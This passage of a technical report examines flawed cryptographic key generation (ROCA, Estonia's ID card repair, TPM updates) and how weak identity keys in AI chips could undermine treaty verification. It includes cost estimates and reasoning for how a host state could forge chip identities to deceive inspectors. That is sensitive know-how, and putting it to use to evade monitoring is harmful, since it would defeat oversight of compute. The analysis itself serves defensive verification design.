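An attacker now has to know or guess both numbers. If the chip's generator is so bad that *a* has only 256 possible values, the key is still safe from anyone who doesn't know *b*. But the outside party, or anyone who intercepted *b*, could work out the key and sign in the chip's place. Encrypting *b* with a key the chip made doesn't help if that key is weak too. No protocol can protect a chip that has no secrets of its own from someone who sees every message. The outside party would have to deliver *b* over a connection that nobody can tap, such as a cable in a guarded room. Several parties could also contribute numbers by different routes, so that an attacker would need all of them.

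RSA takes more work, because the sum of two large primes isn't prime. In Juels and Guajardo's scheme, the two parties fix random starting points together, and the chip looks for primes close to them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the primes are close enough to those points, without revealing the primes. Infineon's formula would fail here, because it can produce so few of the possible primes that practically none would be close enough to a random starting point. In 2020 Olivier Blazy, Patrick Towa and Damien Vergnaud went further, with a way for a device to prove that it followed a prescribed procedure for generating its key. Such proofs add computation and complicated code, which may contain mistakes.

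These proofs cover only key generation. A malicious chip could still leak the key later through the random numbers in its signatures.

### Factory secrets and multiple sources

A manufacturer can avoid the chip's generator by making a secret elsewhere and writing it into the chip, which derives its keys from that secret. One good generator at the factory is easier to monitor than thousands of small ones. But customers have to trust the manufacturer to erase its copies, and they also have to trust any government that can compel the manufacturer. The secrets for 100,000 chips, at 256 bits each, take up only 3.2 megabytes, so a single theft could expose them all. A flaw in the factory's generator would also affect every chip. The chip can reduce these risks by hashing the factory secret together with random bits of its own, so that an attacker has to know both.

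Combining several sources inside the chip works on the same principle. If the sources are independent and the chip mixes them properly, the result is at least as hard to guess as the best source, up to the length of the output. Two independent sources that each fail one time in 1,000 would fail together one time in a million. This calculation is wrong if both sources depend on the same software or power supply. A malicious source that can see the others' output before adding its own may also be able to bias the result. Poor mixing can also waste good sources, as in the newer Coldcards, which threw away most of the random data from their two extra security chips.

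### Raw noise and open designs

In NIST's entropy assessments, the vendor supplies the raw noise samples. With a test port, a customer or inspector could take samples from the chips they receive, before conditioning hides any defects. But anyone who reads the noise while the chip is making a key may be able to reconstruct that key, so the manufacturer would need to disable the port permanently before the chip makes any keys for real use. The tester would also have to trust that the port shows the real noise source and that the key generator uses that source, which the Coldcard's key generator did not.

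Publishing the design would let outsiders look for such mistakes, but it does not guarantee that anyone looks in the right place. The Debian and Coldcard flaws were both in public source code. The manufacturer would also give up trade secrets, and customers would still need evidence that the chip matches the published design. Becker's team showed that even a photograph of the circuit may not be enough to prove the match.

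## Replacing weak keys in devices already in use

A better design protects only new keys, so devices already in use keep their weak keys until somebody replaces them. Replacing them after ROCA took a lot of work because Infineon's library had made keys for both national identity cards and laptops.

### How far ROCA had spread

When CRoCS announced the flaw in October 2017, it had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be 100 to 1,000 times as many. Most of the confirmed keys probably belonged to Estonian identity cards. Nemec and colleagues list only about 79,000 vulnerable keys from their own searches, and 96% of those came from Estonia:

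| Where the researchers looked | Size of the search | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian citizens' cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 keys |
| Estonian e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) | 4,414 people | 4,414 keys |
| Laptops with a TPM | 41 models | 10 models |
| Keys for encrypted email (PGP) | 9 million keys | 2,892 keys |
| Login keys of developers on GitHub | 4.7 million keys | 447 keys |
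| Website certificates | Over 100 million | 15 keys |
| CAs that browsers trust | 2,042 certificates | None |

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), gives a total of 1 billion chips or more. Both figures are hard to check because few issuers of passports or access cards publish their holders' keys.

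The researchers had agreed to give Infineon eight months before they went public. anarc.at's *ROCA* reports that Bernstein and Lange questioned this delay, and compares it with the 90 days that Google's security team usually allows. The delay did help Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu, which had all released updates or guidance by the announcement. But Estonia heard about the flaw only on 30 August, 47 days before the announcement, and from the researchers rather than its supplier, a problem that a shorter delay would not have solved.

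### Estonia's identity cards

About 800,000 Estonian cards had the flaw, enough for more than half the population. Estonians use the cards to log in to roughly 5,000 public and private services and to sign documents with legal force. The government told the public on 5 September but left the cards working. In ERR News' *Potential security risk could affect 750* (2017), a minister said the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards".

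*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, explains why Estonia chose to repair the cards. Some important services accepted only the card, so blocking it would have disrupted the whole country and probably pushed people towards less secure substitutes. Replacing every card would have taken at least a year, because the state would have had to choose a new chip, test and certify the new card, and hand out the cards at police offices with few staff.

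The police first closed the public directory of card keys as a precaution, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian institute. This made new attacks harder, because an attacker needs the public key, but it could not protect keys that people had already downloaded. The researchers alone had collected the keys of about a tenth of citizens. The state also kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October, eight weeks after it learned of the flaw.

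The repair had to work on the existing cards. Estonian rules require a card to generate its own signing keys and never release them, so the state could not generate good RSA keys elsewhere and load them onto the cards. The chip could not generate 3,072-bit RSA keys, which resist the attack much better, but it supported elliptic-curve keys, which ROCA does not affect. Cybernetica and its partners chose a standard 384-bit curve, mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it.

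Estonia was lucky in two other ways. Mobile-ID, the phone version of the digital identity, had switched to elliptic curves some years earlier, so most signing software could already handle them. The state also had a system for updating cards over the internet; RIA's *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today* (2016) describes its launch. Developers still had to change the card's drivers, many websites and the software for encrypting files.

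In mid-October the police still saw no reason to suspend any certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. The update software came out on 25 October, and the main effort began on 31 October with several technical problems, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). By then the researchers were publishing the full attack. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. The prime minister explained that the threat "has become real", according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

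Owners of suspended cards could not use them online but could renew them until the end of March 2018. By three days before that deadline, people had renewed 471,000 cards, 72% of them remotely and the rest at police offices (RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018)). ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reports that about 18,000 older cards could be renewed only in person.

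RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000 renewed cards, or 95% of those that people had used electronically in the past year. The state revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others on 1 April. More than a third of the vulnerable cards therefore still had their old keys after five months, despite a working remote update and a firm deadline. Most of their owners probably didn't care, since they had not used the card online for a year. RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

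### Costs and the dispute with Gemalto

RIA spent €1,115,616 on development, extra staff, a telephone helpline and a public information campaign, according to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*. That is a little over €2 per renewed card, not counting the costs to the police and to every service that had to change its software. The police demanded €20 million from Gemalto, which made the cards.

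They also sued Gemalto for about €300,000 for failing to pass on what it knew. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that Gemalto confirmed the flaw only on 5 September, a day after the police asked about it. The head of a Gemalto subsidiary claimed he had tried to warn the authorities that summer but they had rebuffed him. The prime minister and a former president strongly denied this, according to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*. A claim for €152 million, unrelated to ROCA, concerned more than 74,000 cards whose keys Gemalto had generated outside the chip, in breach of the contract.

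### Slovakia and other countries

Slovakia's national card had the same flaw, and signatures made with it can also replace handwritten ones. Slovakia had no public directory like Estonia's, so Nemec and colleagues could examine only a few physical documents. They found two vulnerable Slovak cards but could not tell whether the flaw affected all cards or only one production series.

RIA also lists Austria, Spain, Italy, Poland and several other countries that used the flawed chips in identity documents. It reports that other countries revoked the affected certificates, while Estonia could suspend them and let people renew their cards at home. Revocation stops a forger as well as suspension does, but it cannot be undone. In Estonia, anyone who missed the renewal deadline had to apply and pay for a new card.

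### Why a TPM update did not repair old keys

The flaw affected six groups of Infineon TPMs. This table is based on a notice to customers, Infineon's *Introduction of TPM firmware security update regarding RSA key generation* (2017):

| Chip and TPM version | Newest vulnerable firmware | Repaired firmware | Planned delivery in new chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLB 9645 (1.2) | 133.32 and 149.32 | 133.33 | January 2018 |
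| SLB 9655 and 9656 (1.2) | 4.33 | 4.34 | February 2018 |
| SLB 9660 (1.2) | 4.42 | 4.43 | November 2017 |
| SLB 9670 (1.2) | 6.42 | 6.43 | December 2017 |
| SLB 9665 (2.0) | 5.61 | 5.62 | October 2017 |
| SLB 9670 (2.0) | 7.61 | 7.62 | October 2017 |

Owners of existing computers had to get the firmware from the computer's maker, as with AMD's microcode. Some owners could never get it. For example, Fujitsu's *Infineon TPM Vulnerability* states that the company would not patch systems it no longer supported.

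New firmware also leaves existing keys unchanged, so the owner has to make the TPM discard each weak key and generate another.

The most important key to replace is the storage root key, which the TPM generates during initial setup. A TPM has room for only a few keys, so it encrypts the rest with the storage root key and keeps them outside the chip. An attacker who factors the storage root key can decrypt all of these keys, including strong ones. Some may be attestation keys, which the attacker could use to forge reports on the computer's state.

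To replace the storage root key, the owner has to clear the TPM, which breaks everything that depends on the old keys. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) warns that clearing a TPM without a recovery plan can make encrypted data permanently unavailable. On Chromebooks, installing the firmware update automatically wiped the TPM and all the user's local files. Google therefore told owners on its Chromium OS site that they could skip the update if they didn't use the affected features.

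A few Chromebooks kept a weak storage root key after the update. This could happen if the installation failed and the owner finished it with a recovery disk. The firmware version was then correct, but the old key remained, and the owner had to wipe the device again. Microsoft's checking script addressed the same risk by comparing the current firmware version with the version at the time the TPM was last cleared. If the two differed, the script displayed an instruction to clear the TPM again.

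Infineon's notice lists firmware 149.32 as vulnerable, but Microsoft's script would report a TPM with that firmware as safe because it looks only for version numbers beginning with 4, 5, 6, 7 or 133. CRoCS recommended generating a key on the device and running the ROCA test on it, which is more reliable.

Weak keys also remained outside the TPMs. Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for logging in to company networks without a password, stores each user's public key in a central directory. In 2019 Microsoft warned that some directories still contained public keys from before the firmware update. An attacker could factor one and log in as its owner, even if the owner's TPM was fully repaired, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Issues Advisory for Windows Hello for Business*. Two years after the original repair, Microsoft released a tool to find and delete these keys.

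### Why endorsement keys mattered most

Infineon says it made its TPMs' endorsement keys with the slower algorithm, so neither the keys nor their certificates needed replacing. An owner can check this, because the ROCA test needs only the public half of the key.

Attestation keys were different because the TPM makes them itself. Google warned that an attacker who factored a Chromebook's attestation key could impersonate that Chromebook from any other computer. Microsoft had a similar problem with Device Health Attestation, a service that reports whether a Windows computer started up safely. An organisation could set the service to rely on the certificate for either the attestation key or the endorsement key. Microsoft said that if the service relied on the attestation key's certificate, reports from a device whose owner had broken its software restrictions could not be trusted. It told organisations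 running their own service to switch to the endorsement key's certificate and update the firmware.

Full recovery was possible because the endorsement key was sound. After the owner updated and cleared the TPM, the TPM could generate a new attestation key, and a CA could certify that key after the usual challenge to the endorsement key.

If Infineon had used its fast algorithm for endorsement keys too, this procedure would have been useless, because an attacker could have passed the same challenge. Nemec and colleagues note that the endorsement key is permanent and that replacing just the TPM in a laptop is close to impossible, so organisations would have had to replace the laptops.

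The CA also needs to know that repaired firmware generated the new attestation key. *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version*, the Trusted Computing Group's guidance, describes how a verifier can use a TPM's endorsement key to learn the TPM's current firmware version. But the current version does not show which version generated a key, so after ROCA a careful CA would also test the key itself.

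Newer TPMs have some protection against a flaw in one type of key. An Infineon datasheet (2024) lists three endorsement keys in one model, one RSA and two elliptic-curve, each with its own certificate. A CA could stop accepting the RSA key and still recognize the chip by an elliptic-curve key. Estonia had the same advantage with a card that supported two kinds of cryptography. The extra keys would not help if the same faulty random number generator had produced all three.

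### The general procedure

Both recoveries followed roughly the same steps:

1. **Detect.** Find every device with a weak key. ROCA's fingerprint made this unusually easy. For a badly seeded DRBG, the owner would have to go by model, firmware version and date.
2. **Stop trusting.** Refuse the old keys, if possible in a way that can be reversed.
3. **Regenerate.** Make new keys with repaired firmware, a different algorithm or a different device.
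4. **Re-enrol.** Have each device prove which device it is, then certify its new key.
5. **Revoke.** Cancel the old certificates for good and delete the old public keys wherever a system still accepts them.

Microsoft told companies with their own CAs to reject pending requests for certificates on weak keys, delete stored copies of old revocation lists from every affected computer, and make sure no administrator could accidentally reverse a revocation. Revocation has no effect in software that never checks for it, as the eMudhra case showed. Companies also had to re-encrypt old data, though this can't protect copies an attacker has already taken.

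### Secrets fused into the chip

The H100 derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. If a chip that uses this method has a weak fused secret, regenerating the key does not fix the problem. A firmware update changes the measurements, so the chip gets a new key and certificate and appears to be repaired, but an attacker who broke the old key by finding the fused secret can compute the new one immediately.

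The chip would need a second secret, stored in spare fuses or in protected memory that is still writable. The manufacturer has to provide for this before selling the chip. If it has not, the only real repair is new hardware. Yubico faced a simpler version of this problem with the YubiKey 4, whose firmware nobody can update after sale, and replaced the tokens for free.

### When the old key is the only proof of identity

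Re-enrolment is the hardest step to repair remotely. Suppose a device sends its CA a new public key and signs the request with its old private key. An attacker who has computed the old key can send an equally valid request with a different public key. A fresh challenge from the CA doesn't help, because the attacker can sign that too.

The CA issues the certificate to whoever requests it first. If the attacker is first, the situation is worse than before, because the attacker now has a certificate for a strong key that passes every test for weak ones. The CA may notice when the real device also requests a certificate, but it can't tell from the signatures which request is genuine. If the device's owner is the one cheating, there will be no second request to alert the CA.

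The CA therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the weak key. For TPMs, this was the endorsement key. In Estonia, people could go to a police office, where an official could compare the card and its photograph with the holder. An inspector would need another way to recognize a machine, such as a physical feature recorded before the flaw became known.

Replacing keys quickly can help a little. Breaking a 2048-bit ROCA key takes many processor-years, so a CA that re-enrolled all its devices on the day it learned of the flaw would finish before an attacker who started that day, but not before one who had started earlier. A key with 40 bits of entropy can be broken too quickly for prompt replacement to help.

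### Reports signed before the flaw came to light

Replacing a weak key does not protect the signatures already made with it. Once outsiders can compute the private key, they can sign a document today and date it three years ago, making it indistinguishable from a genuine document signed then.

Estonia had largely solved this problem in advance. Its legally binding signatures have always carried a time stamp from an independent service, which records when it received a fingerprint of the signed document. A forger who computes a card's key in 2018 can't obtain a stamp from 2016. Cybernetica argues that documents therefore remained authentic, since their owners could show they had signed them before the flaw became known.

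This legal rule is sensible, but it depends on nobody having known about the flaw earlier. Bernstein and Lange suspected that serious attackers had known for years. Such an attacker could have forged a signature in 2016 and had it time-stamped the same day, and the stamp would prove only that the signature existed then, not who made it.

Signed reports from a chip have the same weakness. A verifier can have the chip include a fresh random number in each report, which proves that the report was made after the request, but anyone with the private key could have made it. The verifier's records may convince the verifier, but not a third party who suspects the verifier of computing the key. A second signature on each report, from a key with a separate origin, would make both kinds of forgery much harder. It has to be included from the start, because nobody can credibly add it after the first key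 has failed.

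## Identity and attestation keys of AI chips under a treaty

An AI chip's identity usually depends on a secret that the maker writes into the chip at the factory. If that secret is guessable, a firmware update can't fix it. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements would use keys based on such secrets to identify chips and sign reports on what they run, so a weak secret could let someone mislead a verifier for as long as the chip is in use.

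### Where a chip's secret comes from

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each H100 during manufacture. According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor on the chip can read it. Gu and colleagues don't show where the key's random bits come from. The chip might generate the key itself, or a machine at the factory might generate it and write it into the fuses. NVIDIA publishes few details about this part of its chips, and a company talk and the company's patents differ on which processor handles attestation. Outsiders therefore don't know which generator to examine.

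*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier can get two signed statements from a server with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The server's Intel processor signs a measurement of the software, and the NVIDIA chip signs a report about itself. Forging both statements would require a key from each maker.

Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, is much better documented. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to its specification, and Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using it in some of their chips. It follows the DICE standard, set out in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Like the H100, a DICE chip derives keys from a unique secret and a fingerprint of the first code it runs.

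CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a factory gives such a chip its identity:

1. The factory tests the chip and switches it to manufacturing mode.
2. Test equipment has a random 512-bit seed written into the chip's fuses.
3. The chip derives its identity key pair from the seed and outputs a certificate request.
4. An HSM checks the request and signs the certificate.
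5. The factory locks the chip into production mode.

After that, nobody can change the seed, although the owner can erase it when the chip is retired.

Version 2.0 of the specification, which CHIPS Alliance released in July 2025, allows the seed to come from either the chip's own random number generator or an outside device at the factory, such as an HSM. A chip that generates its own seed does not have to reveal it to any factory machine, but it generates the seed only once, at one of its first start-ups. A fault that lasts a few seconds, like the one that affected YubiKeys after power-up, could therefore weaken the identity permanently. With an HSM, the factory can monitor one generator closely, but CHIPS Alliance warns that the equipment might put the same seed into several chips. The specification leaves factory security and analogue circuits, which would include the noise source, to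 each chip maker.

The specification also calls the identity key "not renewable". To reduce dependence on it, the owner can later add up to 256 random bits, which the chip mixes with the factory seed to derive a second identity key. This protects a company if someone has stolen the factory seeds of the chips it buys. It would not protect a treaty verifier, because the owner would be the host state, which would know the bits it had added. If the host had also worked out the factory seed, it could compute the new key. To prevent this, the verifier would have to contribute some of the bits, as in the joint key generation described earlier.

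### What the proposals use the keys for

States may refuse to sign an agreement they can't verify, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out. Chips are harder to count than nuclear material because border detectors can pick up radiation but not AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations. Four include verification features inside the chips, and all four also include inspectors and monitoring from outside the chip.

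A register needs a reliable way to tell chips apart, and serial numbers are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled chips to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the original servers' serial-number stickers. The paper suggests checking serial numbers first, then switching a chip on and using its key to verify its identity. A guessable key would make that second check unreliable too.

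Location checks use the same keys. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge came from at most 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers narrow down the position. The measurement locates whatever holds the private key, so if the host has a copy, the verifier could measure the distance correctly and still be wrong about where the chip is.

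This kind of check is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have tried a basic version on the H100, and NVIDIA is working on one for Blackwell.

The most ambitious use of these keys is to sign workload reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced an AI model. The verifier could then check whether a training run followed the rules. This needs a secure private key, which the paper defines as one that the host cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence of tampering. A guessable key would meet that definition, because the host could compute it on another machine without touching the chip. The definition should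 also require a minimum amount of entropy.

Other researchers propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. A small processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would sit beside the AI chip, check how the chip is used and sign the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a secure random number generator among the processor's requirements. Because the design would be new, reviewers could examine key generation before the devices were made, but flaws would still be possible.

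### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, if enacted, would give the U.S. Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), location checks are one of about four options, and Commerce could choose on-site audits instead.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Congress has been considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who backs the bill said NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet the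 requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

One year is too short to design a new AI chip and bring it to market, so if Commerce chose location checks, those checks would mostly rely on keys in chips that companies had already designed or sold.

### What a verifier would wrongly believe

The failures in earlier products would have different consequences under a treaty:

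| Failure | What the verifier would wrongly believe | Chips affected | Would anyone notice? | Repair after fusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant output (AMD) | That a report identifies one chip, when many chips have the same key | All that made their secret while the fault was present | Yes, if the verifier compares public keys | No, unless the chip has room for a second secret |
| Low-entropy seed (Coldcard) | That only the named chip could have signed the report | Usually every chip of that model | Probably not, if the seed has more than about 32 bits of entropy | No, with the same exception |
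| Structured key (ROCA) | That only the named chip could have signed the report | All with the same key-generation code | Yes for a known pattern, perhaps not for a new one | Only if the secret is sound and new firmware can derive a different key from it |
| Biased signature nonce (YubiKey) | That the private key is still secret | All that signed with the faulty code | Probably not, because each signature is valid | Firmware can fix later signatures but not a key that has already leaked |
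| Weak CA key (eMudhra) | That chips which don't exist are genuine | Any number of invented chips, plus doubt about all the real ones | Yes, if the verifier tests the CA's key or compares the register with production records | Yes, a CA with a new key can certify the chips' sound keys again |

A low-entropy seed is probably the most dangerous of these, because it is hard to detect and, in most chips, impossible to repair. If the seeds had 32 bits of entropy, a register of 10,000 public keys would have only about a 1% chance of containing a duplicate. A weak CA key can do more damage at first, but a verifier with its own list of the chips' public keys could recover without replacing any hardware.

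A structured key might also be permanent. In Caliptra, the code that derives the identity key is in read-only memory, so the maker can't update it after production.

### How a treaty differs from commerce

A company that owns AI chips normally wants their keys to stay secret, so it has good reason to report a flaw and install the fix. A host state that wants to cheat would benefit from the flaw and keep quiet about it. AMD's faults became public because people complained that their computers didn't work, and researchers reported ROCA and the eMudhra keys. A verifier can't count on similar warnings from a host.

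The host also has the chips and plenty of computing power. NVIDIA's security model for the H100 covers attackers who may control the server but excludes those who open the chip package and probe the circuits. Caliptra's specification has a similar exclusion. A state could attempt such an attack, but it would risk destroying the chip and might leave marks for an inspector to find, whereas computing a weak key from public data would leave none.

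*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that a GPU's signed report is only as trustworthy as the vendor's whole chain of keys. If the chip maker is based in the verifier's country, the host may fear that the verifier kept copies of the factory secrets and could forge evidence against it. If the host makes the chips, the verifier may fear a back door that hides violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites the suspected back door in the Dual EC generator as a reason states might reject an existing design, even an open one.

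One proposal is for rival blocs to design the security processor together, with each side justifying its choices to the other. Another is for each bloc to supply its own processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. Comparing outputs works for calculations but not for generating keys, because two good random number generators should never produce the same output. Each processor would therefore need its own key, and a valid attestation report would need both signatures.

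### When a state disowns a genuine report

A flaw can help a guilty host even if nobody has ever exploited it. Suppose a chip signs a report that shows a forbidden training run, and researchers later discover that the chip's key was guessable. The host can then claim that the verifier forged the report. The verifier may know this is false but have no way to prove it to other countries.

An incriminating report is much weaker evidence if many people could have computed the key used to sign it. Suppose a treaty violation would certainly produce such a report, and outside observers initially think there is a 10% chance that the host has committed one. With a sound key, the chance that someone has forged a report against an innocent host might be 1 in 10,000, so observers who see a report could be 99.9% sure of a violation. With the weak key, the chance of a forgery might be 1 in 10, and the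 observers could be only 53% sure. These figures are invented, but the drop would be large for any similar numbers.

A second signature from a key with a separate origin would help, as it would with the older reports discussed earlier. The treaty could also deter a host from disowning its chips. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors monitor chip use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft requires the host to switch off any hardware that can't be verified, and inspectors check that it stays off. Under that rule, a host that called its chips' keys worthless could no longer use the chips.

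### The price of one forged identity and of 10,000

At 2017 prices, breaking a 2048-bit ROCA key cost about $20,000 on average and $40,000 at worst. Forging one AI chip's identity might be worth that much if a single report mattered a great deal, but it could hide only one chip. Hiding a whole data centre would require thousands of identities. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect sites with more than about 10,000 chips like the H100.

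The table gives average costs for both cases. The 40-bit examples use the hourly price from the ROCA estimate and the guessing speed given earlier for a common 256-bit curve. Guessing keys on a 384-bit curve would cost several times more.

| Flaw | One identity | 10,000 identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROCA in every chip's key | $20,000 | $200 million |
| ROCA in the CA's key | $20,000 | $20,000 |
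| 40-bit seed, with each chip's serial number mixed in | $76 | $760,000 |
| 40-bit seed, with nothing specific to the chip mixed in | $76 | At most $150 |

An attacker using ROCA has to break each key separately, so hiding a large data centre this way would be expensive with rented computers. Forging the identities of 10,000 chips would cost about $200 million, compared with $300 million for the chips themselves at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use for the H100. A state with a million processor cores of its own could break the 10,000 keys in about eight months, and the electricity would cost less than $10 million.

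Under a strict treaty, even small numbers of chips would matter. MIRI's draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites. Breaking 16 ROCA keys on rented computers would cost about $320,000 on average, less than the roughly $500,000 that 16 such chips cost in 2025.

ROCA doesn't affect the current identity keys of NVIDIA's GPUs and Caliptra because they are elliptic-curve keys, which don't have to be prime. But these keys still have to be unpredictable, and the other failures in the earlier table apply to them. A low-entropy seed could make them far easier to break than a ROCA key.

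### What post-quantum keys change

A large enough quantum computer could compute elliptic-curve private keys from public ones. Caliptra 2.0 therefore gives each chip a second identity key for ML-DSA-87, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve one. A chip can sign with both keys, in which case a forger would normally have to break both schemes.

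Signing with two keys doesn't protect against a weak seed, because Caliptra derives both keys from the same 512-bit secret. If only 256 values of that secret were possible, there would be only 256 possible pairs of keys. The two signatures would look like independent evidence, but anyone who guessed the secret could forge both. A separate seed for each key, preferably from a separate generator, would fix this.

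ML-DSA removes some of the other risks. A chip expands a 256-bit seed into the key with a hash function, so designers have no reason to take shortcuts like Infineon's with primes. Each signature still needs a secret one-time value, but the chip calculates it from the message and a secret part of the key, optionally adding fresh random bits. Signatures should therefore stay safe even if the random number generator fails after the chip leaves the factory. However, ML-DSA code is newer than elliptic-curve code, so reviewers have had less time to find mistakes in it.

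Post-quantum signatures also matter for old reports. A treaty may last for decades, and a host could eventually disown a report with an elliptic-curve signature on the grounds that a rival could have forged it with a quantum computer. Chips that have only an elliptic-curve identity should receive any post-quantum key soon, while the old key can still be used to authenticate the new one.

### Is attestation on existing chips good enough?

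Some researchers want to start with the chips that companies already have. An article in Lawfare argues that the security features behind attestation are "probably enough to get us started with verification". It cites a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used these features for confidential tests of AI models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is more cautious but also describes an interim role for existing chips while developers build more trustworthy hardware. It says existing chips would be fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated state with unlimited physical access.

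There is a good case for starting this way. An early agreement might cover only a few declared data centres, and a host that wanted to cheat would need to find a usable flaw, forge enough identities to hide something important, and keep its staff quiet about both. If states wait for perfect hardware, they could have no verification when they are ready to negotiate. None of the cases in earlier sections shows that the keys in current AI chips are weak.

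Baker and colleagues are much less confident, and expect the security features in current and next-generation chips to be breakable, partly because makers put performance first and rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their designs. They mention an Intel TPM that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. Replacing four million H100s because of a permanent hardware flaw would cost about $120 billion. They would add power sensors, interviews, whistleblower programmes and network taps that record data passing between chips.

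*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that doesn't need chips both sides trust. Developers could add it to existing data centres, and guards and inspectors would make sure the equipment was wired correctly. The system could still use signing keys, but never as the only defence against counterfeits or tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise argue that more physical access can often make up for immature technology.

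A host may see a network tap as a spying device, and the methods for analysing its data are not ready. A tap or sensor would also need a key to sign its readings, so its makers would face the same key-generation problem as chip makers. That problem is easier to solve for a small, replaceable device that both sides can inspect. But if the verifier supplies the device and knows its key, the host can deny that the readings are genuine.

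Inspectors can use random physical checks to compensate for weak keys if a host hides many chips, but not easily if it hides only a few. Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips at one site, but 500 are missing and the host uses forged identities to answer for them. An inspector who picks 59 chips at random and checks whether each one is in its rack and works has a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, the inspector would have to check about 1,700 for the same chance.

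Existing attestation seems good enough for an early agreement that limits large data centres and allows random inspections. It is not good enough as the only evidence, particularly if the treaty sets a low threshold, like the 16 chips in MIRI's draft. The Super Micro case supports using both attestation and inspection, because inspectors who relied on stickers could mistake a replica for a real server, while a working chip with a sound key would have been much harder to imitate.

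### Reviewing key generation before the fuses are set

Once the factory has locked the fuses, outsiders can test only the public keys and signatures. Before that, reviewers can examine the whole process and even read the secret seeds of chips that will never go on sale. This is valuable because elliptic-curve arithmetic hides most patterns in a private key. The cases in earlier sections support the following steps:

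1. **Trace the random bits.** Reviewers follow them from the noise source to the fuses in the final hardware and firmware. Coldcard had a working generator, but its seeds came from a different one.
2. **Test the noise source in bad conditions.** They take raw samples after many restarts, under heavy load, and at the limits of temperature and voltage. AMD's Zen 5 fault appeared under load.
3. **Compare seeds from test chips.** The factory makes seeds on several thousand chips with its normal procedure. Reviewers read the seeds, look for repeats and patterns, and then destroy the chips. This would have exposed the fault in Taiwan's cards.
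4. **Mix in outside randomness.** Each chip combines its own random bits with bits from another source, preferably with a contribution from each side.
5. **Check the signing code.** The chip should not need a fresh random number for every elliptic-curve signature, which was the YubiKeys' main weakness.
6. **Check every certificate.** The CA compares the public key from the chip with the one in the certificate and with all earlier keys. Reviewers also check the CA's own keys, as eMudhra should have done.
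7. **Leave room for a second secret.** Spare fuses would allow the owner and the verifier to replace a bad seed without replacing the chip.

As with public keys, seeds can be weak even if a check finds no repeats. Confidence in the seeds has to come mainly from understanding the circuit and mixing independent sources.

Caliptra is a partial precedent for such a review. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group (2023) to examine the design's permanent start-up code and its firmware. Caliptra's developers had fixed all the reported problems by 13 October 2023, five months before releasing version 1.0 of the specification. The review covered the code, so a chip maker that uses Caliptra would still need someone to examine its own noise source and factory.

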